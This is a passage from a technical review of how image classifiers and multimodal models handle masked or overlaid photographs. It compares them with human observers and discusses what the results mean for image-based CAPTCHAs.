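All three aligned models did worse than all four models with 14-pixel patches. Size and training data could explain much of this, since ViT-L/14 has more than three times as many parameters as ViT-B/16 and was trained on 400 million captioned images before fine-tuning. BEiTv2-L/16 is a better comparison because it matches ViT-L/14 in both model size and input size. Their scores differ by less than 5 points on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched, but by 28 points on the checkerboard. The cause of the larger gap is therefore fairly specific to the checkerboard. It could be the misalignment, if false edges help a network detect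 the change in brightness, but it could equally be something in the training.

ViT-L/14's average of 98.6% is surprising. It implies that the model classified at least 93% of the images correctly at the strongest distortion level, where ViT-H classified 56.6% correctly. It is also slightly higher than the 97.8% that ViT-H reached after training on the distortions. Someone should repeat this measurement before basing an explanation on it.

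Resizing may also have destroyed the alignment before the images reached the models. Enlarging a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels stretches the 16-pixel cells to 18.3 pixels, so they no longer match the patches. These results are evidence against a large benefit from matching a grid's size to the patches, but they don't rule out a small one. Shifting the grid by eight pixels and running the same ViT-B/16 again would still be the direct test.

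Doing well on the checkerboard doesn't guarantee robustness to coloured masks. OpenAI's original CLIP version of ViT-L/14 had an ASR of 38.9% under Zimmerli and colleagues' polygons. That model lacked the later fine-tuning, and it had a harder task because it had to choose among 1,000 classes instead of 16. Still, the polygons change both hue and fine detail, which a brightness grid leaves mostly intact at the lower levels.

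### Multimodal models from 2024 to 2026

Li and colleagues also tested the 2024 versions of two chatbots that accept images. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, close to ConvNeXt-XXL. Both did better than ConvNeXt-XXL on the checkerboard and stickers, and worse on Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Glitched. The chatbots received the 16 class names in the prompt, with examples of each, so their task wasn't quite the same as the image classifiers'.

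When GPT-4o misidentified a picture with stickers, it typically named something shown on the stickers. In one case it answered "butterfly" for a photograph of fruit and explained that many of the small images contained butterflies. The test counts this as an error, but it differs from failing to recognize what is visible. Plain circles and polygons don't contain competing objects.

No LAION-C scores appear to be available for the leading models of 2026, though researchers still use the distortions. *Back to Source* (2026) applied all six, with the public code's default settings, to test methods that adapt a model while it is in use. Its results don't show how well newer models perform on these distortions without such adaptation.

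Tests of newer models with other distortions have had mixed results. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions about images, Saxena and colleagues found that a grid mask was among the five most harmful changes at low severity for Gemma3-12B and for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3.5. Glass blur was worse for all three, and zoom blur and enlarged low-resolution images were among the worst at high severity. Blur is common on the web, so familiarity with a distortion evidently doesn't make a model immune to it. Many of these questions depend on small text or details in diagrams, which blur can destroy, so the ranking may differ for photographs of objects.

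*BRUCE* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on science questions with increasingly damaged images. Its results are hard to compare with LAION-C's because the models also need to know the science. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions even with clean images, so its score could not fall any further when the images were damaged. *BRUCE* attributes this to the difficulty of the questions, but a problem with the format or scoring of the answers seems more likely, because the questions are multiple-choice and even random guessing should get some of them right.

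## What training on masked images repairs

A classifier can fail on a masked photograph because the overlay destroyed the details that identify the object, or because the classifier never learned to use the details that survived. If a model retrained on masked images recognizes objects under the mask, enough information must have survived. Continued failure doesn't settle the question, since the information may be gone or the training may have been inadequate.

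For polygon grids and most of the LAION-C distortions, much of the problem is a lack of suitable training. After training on masked images, a ResNet50 that had failed almost completely under dense hexagons classified most images correctly. The improvement carried over much better to new shapes than to new colours.

### Retraining ResNet50

Zimmerli and colleagues took a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it (continued its training on new data). They made three versions, training each for three epochs (passes through the training photographs). They put masks of about 25% opacity on half of the images and let all the network's weights change.

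| Version | Training masks | Colour schemes |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | Triangles, four per row, nested in pairs | C1 |
| v2 | Triangles, four per row, nested in pairs | C1 and C2 |
| v3 | Chosen at random from 48 combinations of sides, density and nesting | C1 and C2 |

The paper's discussion also mentions a "ResNet50-v4", which doesn't appear in its list of training runs. The description of v4 (random masks and two colour schemes) matches that of v3, so the two names probably refer to the same model.

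The test of v1 used ImageNette's ten classes and a mask that differed from the training mask in having hexagons instead of triangles, seven per row instead of four, and opacities of up to 50%. The colour scheme and the nesting in pairs stayed the same. At 50% opacity, the original ResNet50 classified 26.17% of the images correctly and v1 classified 87.16%, so fine-tuning removed about 83% of the errors. At 38% opacity, accuracy rose from 52.05% to 97.43%.

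ImageNet's validation set has only 500 photographs of these ten classes, so nearly all of ImageNette must come from ImageNet's training images. Both v1 and the original ResNet50 were trained on those images, but only v1 was trained on masked versions of them, which may have given it an extra advantage. The team's other mask tests avoid this problem because they used ImageNet's validation photographs.

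Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.0% to between 75% and 77%, but the masks may not be the only cause. ResNet-50s trained with simpler recipes usually reach about 76% or 77%, so three epochs of plainer training could have undone some of the benefit of the original recipe. Fine-tuning the same model for three epochs on unmasked photographs would show how much of the loss comes from the masks, but the team lists no such run.

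Someone trying to defeat a CAPTCHA could feasibly retrain a model this way. All the study's experiments and testing, including the evaluation of 36 models, took 322.5 hours of computing on gaming graphics cards.

### New shapes and new colours

The fine-tuned networks were largely robust to changes in the mask's geometry. With five-sided polygons, and with twenty-sided ones in a different arrangement, all three had an ASR below 16%, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the original ResNet50. The original network's figures are much closer to its ASR under the four-by-four triangles at 25% opacity (33.7%) than at 50% (92.2%), so the masks in these tests were probably about as faint as those in training.

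Grid density had little effect on the fine-tuned networks either. Their ASRs were similar with three and ten triangles per row, although the ten-per-row grid was among the most harmful masks for the original network. The number of concentric triangles also mattered little. With three at each position, the original network's ASR was 3.3 times that of the worst fine-tuned version. Doubling the opacity from 25% to 50% made v1 only slightly worse.

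Rotating the grid by 45 degrees caused little additional harm, but this is weaker evidence of transfer because the rotated mask was the least harmful one even for the original ResNet50, with an ASR of 25.8%. The rotated mask may leave part of the photograph uncovered.

Colour was the main weakness. The version trained only on C1 (v1) had higher ASRs on C2 and C3. Adding C2 to the training helped with C2, but all three versions did worse on C3, which none had been trained on. The two versions trained on both C1 and C2 were less affected than v1.

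The blending formula suggests why colour might be different. The mask's contribution to each pixel, $ac\,m$, is a vector of red, green and blue values. The opacity $a$ changes the vector's length, while shape, density and rotation change the coverage $c$ and so where the mask appears. Only a new colour $m$ changes the vector's direction. A network could therefore learn to discount a few colours and do well on all the geometric tests while remaining vulnerable to new colours. Nobody has checked whether the fine-tuned ResNet50s work this way.

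Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn to tolerate changes in geometry and colour separately, but one of their results complicates this. On two masks that combined C3 with unfamiliar geometry, the version trained on random masks beat the others by a reported 18%. It was trained on the same two colour schemes as v2, so its lead over v2 must come from the greater variety of shapes and arrangements, unless it is a chance difference between training runs. Two colour schemes are also too few to show what training on a wide range would do. Drawing new colours at random for each training image would test whether the weakness is lasting or just reflects a gap in the training data.

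Similar differences between geometry and colour appear in other tasks. *Sophon* (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions about how dots move or change in size. The models tolerated changes such as a different marker shape, but new colour palettes lowered their accuracy by 11 to 30 points. *DiRGeo* (2026) tested whether methods for following gradual changes in an image also worked for types of change left out of their training. Leaving out colour changes lowered scores by 17.1 to 29.3 points, while leaving out changes such as an object growing lowered them by at most 7.9. Neither experiment used overlays, but both suggest that the result isn't specific to ResNet50.

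### What kind of learning is needed

Some of a ResNet's recovery after fine-tuning may come from changes to the averages stored for batch normalisation. Standard training updates these along with the filters, so after three epochs with masks on half the images, they would reflect a mixture of clean and masked photographs. The network could then process masked images better even if its filters had hardly changed.

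The last layer might also account for some of the gain. Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (*Semantic Apertures*, 2026) made 14,400 images of fogged mirrors in which a clear patch has the shape of one object but shows part of an unrelated scene. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, DINOv2-B identified the object from its shape in 55.4% of plain black shapes but only 6.1% of the mirror images.

Vadaei and colleagues then left DINOv2 and six other networks unchanged and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal features. The probes chose among 100 classes and were tested on photographs left out of their training. Probes trained on plain shapes correctly classified only 1.33% to 12.21% of the mirror images, depending on the network. The best probe trained on mirror images, which used DINOv2's features, reached 36.35%. The features therefore held information about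 the object that a probe trained on plain shapes couldn't use.

Training and testing used the same mirrors and background scenes, so the probes might do worse with new ones. The team also found no proof that the recovered information was specifically about shape. Still, the method would be useful for periodic masks, where one could first update only ResNet50's stored averages, then retrain only its last layer, and finally retrain the whole network. Comparing the three results would show how much of the 61-point improvement requires new filters.

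### A vision transformer trained on LAION-C

A similar experiment shows that much of a transformer's poor performance was also avoidable. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-H on more than 336,000 images made by applying their six distortions to ImageNet training photographs, then tested it on the benchmark, which uses validation photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent and omits the strongest-level results for shapes and stickers because of the contradictions in the published figures.

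| | Average before | Average after | Strongest level before | Strongest level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | | |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | | |
| No distortion | 99.8 | 99.2 | | |

At the strongest level of Vertical Lines, the model that hadn't been trained on masked images classified one in five images correctly, while the trained model classified nine in ten correctly. Most of those images must therefore have contained enough information to identify the broad class. The trained model still misclassified more than half of the strongest mosaics, which could be because the small tiles had destroyed too much information or because the model needed more or better training.

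The trained model's scores are best understood as a lower limit on how much usable information the images contain. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what ordinary models can be expected to achieve, but that bound isn't strict, since ViT-L/14 scored 98.6% on the checkerboard without this training.

Li and colleagues also warn that the trained model probably relies on cues that people don't use. It might identify a boat from patches of water still visible between the stickers. The finding that many images can be classified still holds, because these cues are information too. But a cue that works under one distortion may disappear under another, and the team trained and tested the model on the same six distortions, so the results don't show that ViT-H became more robust in general. Li and colleagues advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis, because its distortions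 are no longer unfamiliar to a model trained on them.

### Why practice often fails to transfer

Earlier research gives good reason to doubt that training on one distortion will help with another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on altered photographs from 16 broad classes. The networks did extremely well on the type of distortion they were trained on. But training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not prepare a network for uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, yet the network did no better than chance on the second.

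This seems to conflict with ResNet50's success on new polygons. One explanation is that changing a triangle to a hexagon affects the network's features less than changing one kind of noise to another. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, 2021) offers a way to measure such differences. The method represents each image alteration as a point in a space of network features, then measures the distance from the test corruption to the nearest training alteration. Smaller distances correlated with better performance.

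By this account, training on a broad range of masks helps because the range is more likely to include a mask close to an unfamiliar one. An easy test would be to calculate whether polygon masks with a new colour scheme are further from the training masks than polygon masks with a new shape. If they are, distance from the training masks could explain both the successful and unsuccessful transfers.

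Mintun also found that popular augmentations (changes to the training images that add variety) were much less effective on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A method that improves the ImageNet-C score may therefore do little to make a model robust to periodic masks.

### Training on small adversarial noise

Adversarial training could offer a more general defence because it prepares a network for a worst case instead of a fixed pattern. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using 48 networks and 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each network against one attack, then tested it against others, including adversarial fog, snow and a wavy texture that covers parts of the image.

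Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the team compared each network with the best results from training against the attack itself:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Here $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)$ is the network's accuracy under attack $A$ at strength $\epsilon_k$, and $\mathrm{ATA}$ is the best accuracy achieved by training against $A$. A score of 100 matches the result of training directly against $A$. The table shows how scores changed as the team raised the L-infinity limit used in training.

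| L-infinity limit in training (of 255) | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity noise | Average score against six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training tripled the average score against unfamiliar attacks at a limit of 4. But training against stronger noise eventually made the network worse at everything except resisting that noise. L2 training did somewhat better, with an average score of 50.7, about half that of direct training. Training against small noise is therefore a partial defence at best, and a high score against that noise can be misleading.

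Results on images closer to masked photographs are less encouraging. Vadaei and colleagues found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 identified 0.2% of objects on the fogged mirrors, while an ordinary one identified 1.6%. On plain shapes, the figures were 12.4% and 32.2%. The plain shapes give the more useful comparison because both networks scored close to zero on the mirrors. The adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean images explains only part of the gap on plain shapes.

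Jabary tried an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the hCaptcha-style masks but left it out of the final results because it performed poorly. The thesis doesn't say whether the model was inaccurate only on masked images or also on clean photographs. A proper test would report accuracy on both, using the strong adversarially trained models now available.

### Preparing for masks nobody has seen

Training directly against overlays can work very well for one attack and hardly at all for others. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes a network trained against Kaleidoscope, an attack that covers images with geometric shapes. The network reached 92.0% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, close to its clean accuracy of 96.0%. Its accuracy averaged 15.1% under eleven other attacks, three of which reduced it to zero.

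Regularization, an extra penalty during training meant to help robustness carry over to other attacks, improved average accuracy under those attacks. The strongest setting raised it to 27.8%, but clean accuracy fell to 46.6% and accuracy under Kaleidoscope itself fell to 44.0%. A milder setting reached 20.8% on the other attacks and kept clean accuracy at 84.0%. The strongest setting lost a lot of accuracy for a modest gain, but many of the eleven attacks may have little in common with overlays, so a network that only had to resist new kinds of overlay might lose less.

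*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness, alongside methods that retrain only selected parts of a network. Another option is to adapt a model while it is in use, as *Back to Source* did with LAION-C's distortions. Adaptation could suit periodic masks well when a service puts the same grid on every image, because the model has many chances to adjust to it. It would be less useful if the grid and its colours changed each time. No published work appears to show that any of these methods reliably protects against periodic masks in unfamiliar colours.

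Changing the architecture hasn't removed the need for adversarial training either. Jabary tested a ResNet that looks at each image at several resolutions and combines predictions from its intermediate layers, hoping that the design alone would make it more robust. The tests included three coloured triangle masks and small adversarial noise. Jabary found the design promising but concluded that it wasn't enough without adversarial training. Limited access to large graphics cards restricted the evaluation to CIFAR-10, which is too easy and too low in resolution to show whether the findings hold for ordinary photographs.

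### What the retrained CNN says about architecture

On ImageNette under the dense hexagons at 50% opacity, the fine-tuned ResNet50 did about as well as DINOv2-B, at 87.16% and 86.52%, and far better than ViT-B/16, at 59.49%. DINOv2-B has more than three times as many parameters and was trained on 142 million images. ResNet50's lead over it is too small to mean much, especially since the fine-tuned ResNet50 was probably trained on masked versions of the same photographs. But the near tie shows that a CNN from 2015 can recognize objects through this pattern, so its failure before fine-tuning can't be due to a fixed limit of convolution.

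The two models still differ in robustness. DINOv2-B did well without training on these masks, whereas ResNet50 needed about 1.9 million masked training examples and remained weaker on new colours. DINOv2-B might also do worse with C2 and C3, but Zimmerli and colleagues tested those schemes only on the ResNet50s.

The experiment also can't show whether CNNs and transformers learn to handle masks equally well, because the team didn't fine-tune a transformer. ViT-H's improvement on LAION-C shows that a transformer can benefit from this kind of training, but that result came from different distortions and a much larger model. ConvNeXt-L and SwinV2-L, which are already closely matched, would make a fairer comparison. Fine-tuning both on the same masks, then testing them on colours left out of the training, would show whether one architecture needs fewer examples or generalizes more widely.

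## People compared with models on masked images

Showing that a mask fools models but not people requires testing people. Two studies from 2025 did so, and their results seem to conflict. When Zimmerli and colleagues covered photographs with a half-transparent grid of hexagons, people classified 93% of them correctly and the best model 87%. On LAION-C, a set of six artificial distortions by Li and colleagues, the average person scored 47.0% and the best model 67.5%.

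### Six people and a grid of hexagons

Zimmerli and colleagues asked six people to sort ImageNette photographs into its ten classes, with no time limit. Each person saw 25 photographs at each of four mask opacities. The mask was the dense hexagon grid (6-7-2 C1), which the team chose because it had the highest ASR for some of their models. Five models, restricted to the same ten class names, classified all of ImageNette. The table gives accuracy in percent.

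| | No mask | 25% opacity | 38% opacity | 50% opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.00 | 97.33 | 96.00 | 93.33 |
| ResNet50, fine-tuned on masks | 99.85 | 99.13 | 97.43 | 87.16 |
| DINOv2-B | 99.97 | 99.26 | 95.82 | 86.52 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.34 | 96.31 | 87.36 | 69.12 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.72 | 98.24 | 90.04 | 59.49 |
| ResNet50 | 99.90 | 89.32 | 52.05 | 26.17 |

In the table, people were more robust than the models only at 50% opacity, although Zimmerli and colleagues write that this was true at every opacity. At 25%, three of the models scored higher than people. At 38%, the fine-tuned ResNet50 scored higher than people, and DINOv2-B scored almost the same as them.

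The human figures are also imprecise. Six people and 25 photographs make 150 answers per opacity, so 93.33% means 140 correct answers. A standard 95% confidence interval for a share $\hat p$ of $n$ answers is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

which gives 88.2% to 96.3%. The two best models fall just below this range. But the formula treats the 150 answers as independent, and the description leaves open whether all six people saw the same 25 photographs. If they did, and if they all failed on the same ones, the sample would be worth only 25 answers and the interval would run from about 77% to 98%. The lead over the two best models could then be chance. The lead over the other three, which is 24 to 67 points, could not.

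The best models misclassified about 13% of all the images in ImageNette. Zimmerli and colleagues describe this as 13% of the images that people identified correctly, but people saw only a tiny part of the dataset, so nobody knows how many of the images they would have got right. The comparison also favours models trained on ImageNet in one way, because their training data included clean versions of most of the photographs.

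The choice of models favours people, because none of the five is larger than base size, about 90 million parameters for the image network. In the team's test with 1,000 classes, the six models with a lower ASR than DINOv2-B under this mask were all larger than it. DINOv2-G's ASR was 18.3%, compared with 60.2% for DINOv2-B. DINOv2-B still reached 86.52% accuracy with ten names, so DINOv2-G might well match people on that easier task, but nobody appears to have tested it.

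### Nineteen people and LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory booth, with a chin rest to fix the viewing distance. Each student saw 600 distorted images, for a total of 11,400 answers. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 class icons. Students earned a small bonus for high scores. The practice rounds used other distortions so that students could not get used to the tested ones beforehand.

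Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% that the team reports for the "best human observer" is an average of the best scores on each distortion rather than one person's score. About six students were tested on each distortion. Averaging the best model's score on each distortion gives 70.5%.

| | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 |
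| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 |
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

Nearly all of EVA-G's lead over people comes from the three distortions that resemble overlays, where it averages 77.2%, compared with 38.8% for the average person. On the other three, which rebuild or rearrange the picture, EVA-G averages 57.7% and the average person 55.1%. The published model results for shapes and stickers contradict each other in places, so those two rows may be unreliable. The checkerboard results don't have such contradictions, and EVA-G leads by 44 points there.

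The result doesn't depend on using a transformer. ConvNeXt-XXL, a CNN, scored 54.8% overall, well above the human average, while the transformer ViT-B/16 scored 47.1%, almost exactly matching it.

### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains part of the conflict, since Li and colleagues included very large models and Zimmerli and colleagues did not. But both teams tested a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, though they used different trained copies. One copy tied with the average person on LAION-C and the other trailed people by 34 points under the hexagons, so the images or the viewing conditions must matter too.

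The two teams also set the difficulty differently. Zimmerli and colleagues chose a mask that was especially hard for models and kept it faint enough for people to see through. Li and colleagues adjusted each distortion so that, at the hardest level, either people or a ViT-B could only guess. These choices partly explain the models' poor results under the hexagons in the first study and the low average for people in the second.

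People's accuracy probably depends most on what the overlay leaves visible. At 50% opacity, the photograph keeps half its contrast under each hexagon, and the pattern repeats, so a person can learn what to ignore. LAION-C's shapes and stickers are opaque and randomly placed, and they hide roughly 62% to 93% of the object, so ignoring them doesn't recover the hidden parts. Visibility can't explain the result for the checkerboard, which hides little at its lower levels, yet the average person scored only 53.1% on it.

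Viewing time could help explain that result. People with no deadline can trace an outline from one gap in a grid to the next or reconsider a doubtful guess. They have much less chance to do either in 2.5 seconds. Neither team varied the viewing time, so its effect is unknown.

The number of classes hardly matters. Correcting for random guessing with $(p-1/K)/(1-1/K)$, where $p$ is accuracy and $K$ the number of classes, changes 93.3% to 92.6% and 47.0% to 43.5%. The choice of classes may matter more, because ImageNette has one kind of dog and one kind of fish among objects such as churches and petrol pumps, while people tested on LAION-C have to tell dogs from cats and primates.

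One experiment could settle most of this. The same people would classify images covered by the hexagon grid and by LAION-C's shapes, each with a 2.5-second limit and with no limit, and the large models would classify the same images.

### Similar scores, different mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced in *Beyond accuracy* (2020):

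$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},\qquad p_e=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance. The measure does not depend on which wrong answer they give, so if a person calls a fish a boat and a model calls it a dog, they count as agreeing.

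Li and colleagues give the range of $\kappa$ between people and models as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another. If two observers are each right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a $\kappa$ of 0.15 means 57.5% agreement and a $\kappa$ of 0.45 means 72.5%.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive reading of $\kappa$. Suppose a model copies some of a person's right-or-wrong outcomes and produces the rest independently. If both have the same accuracy, $\kappa$ equals the share copied. If their accuracies differ, this is usually not true, but it still holds when the person is right on half the images. People were right on 47% of LAION-C, so a $\kappa$ of 0.45 means roughly that the model behaves as if it had copied 45% of its outcomes from a person.

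Different accuracies also limit how high $\kappa$ can go. EVA-G was right 67.5% of the time and people 47.0%, so they must disagree on at least 20.5% of the images. Chance agreement is about 49%, which gives a maximum of

$$\kappa_{\max}=\frac{0.795-0.4895}{1-0.4895}\approx0.60$$

A value of 0.45 is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks.

However, mixing easy and hard levels can raise $\kappa$ even if people and models don't see in similar ways. Suppose both are right on 90% of the easy images and 10% of the hard ones, and their mistakes within each level are unrelated. Over all the images, each is right half the time, they agree on 82%, and $\kappa$ is 0.64. Li and colleagues seem to have compared each model with all the human answers at once, so some of the agreement they found may come from this mixing.

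Only one person saw each image, so the test also lacks a human baseline for how often two people would fail on the same ones. In older data, two people agreed with each other more than a person and a model did. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of that difference to unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues reanalysed an older set of results for 52 models and concluded that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that many of the differences between models were too small to be statistically significant. Error consistency is therefore poor evidence that either transformers or CNNs make more human-like mistakes.

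Some of the chatbots' mistakes were unlike those people make. When Li and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to explain its answers, it described the head and front legs of a dog in a mosaic made from a photograph of a fish. The explanation may not reflect how Gemini reached its answer, but the answer was wrong even at the easiest level of distortion.

### Background cues

Li and colleagues suspect that when stickers cover about 90% of an object, a model can still name it by using whatever background is visible. They didn't test this directly, for example by removing the object and checking whether the models could still name it.

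Zimmerli and colleagues ran the reverse test by cutting objects out of photographs and putting them on new backgrounds. The table gives the ASR for a black background and for a background of smoothly varying random noise.

| | Black background | Noise background |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| SwinV2-L | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 12.1% | 16.9% |
| ResNet50 (CNN) | 18.3% | 22.3% |
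| ViT-B/16 | 24.3% | 36.0% |

All five models kept most of their correct answers without the original background, so they don't depend on it when the whole object is visible. SwinV2-L did much worse with a noisy background than with a black one, which suggests that a background can still affect the answers of a model that doesn't need one. These results don't show what the models do when the object is mostly hidden.

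People could also use the background, but they may have used it less because they were looking for the object and had little time, or because the remaining scraps were too small to interpret. If background cues explain the models' lead, EVA-G's 81.0% on shapes partly measures how well it classifies images from context. The same could be true under the hexagon grid, which leaves the sky behind a parachute half visible.

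### Masks as a test for humans

Jabary and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models still did worse than people on masked images, although they had tested only models. Later results support the narrower claim that people do much better than an ordinary ResNet50 or a base-size ViT under one dense grid at 50% opacity. There is no such evidence for large models, and the best of them do better than people on LAION-C's overlays.

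A CAPTCHA needs to be much easier for people than for programs. If a puzzle showed nine hexagon-covered photographs and required nine correct answers, a person with 93.33% accuracy would pass 54% of the time and DINOv2-B 27% of the time, assuming mistakes are independent. The plain ResNet50 would pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. The mask's value as a test depends on the strongest model available to an attacker, and the published human comparison leaves out the strongest models.

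Multimodal models, which take both images and text, add to the doubt. The two that Li and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both beat the average person on LAION-C overall and on each of the three overlay-like distortions:

| | Average person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 53.1 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 36.5 | 38.1 |

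These were 2024 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them.

*MCA-Bench* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared people with multimodal models on 20 types of CAPTCHA. None used a periodic mask, but one involved selecting the correct squares in a three-by-three grid of pictures. Given two attempts, people passed 96.0% of these puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.0% and GPT-4o 78.0%. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, passed 66.0% before training on such puzzles and 96.5% afterwards.

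In Wu and colleagues' separate table of overall pass rates, the trained model did better than people on seven of the 20 puzzle types, including the picture grid (96.0% against 88.0%). People did far better on puzzles that combine several steps, passing 80.5% of those that required finding and swapping two misplaced tiles, against the model's 1.5%. They also did much better on some puzzles that only require recognizing characters. They passed 92.0% of the classic puzzles that ask for the characters in an image, against 32.0% for the model, and 94.0% of those that ask for upside-down letters, against 52.0%. Some recognition puzzles can therefore still distinguish people from this model, although the picture grid no longer does.

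Some CAPTCHA designers still alter images, but less visibly. Litman and Hajaj (2026), in *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, compute faint noise to fool particular classifiers. No published test appears to compare people with the leading multimodal models of 2026 on the same periodically masked images.
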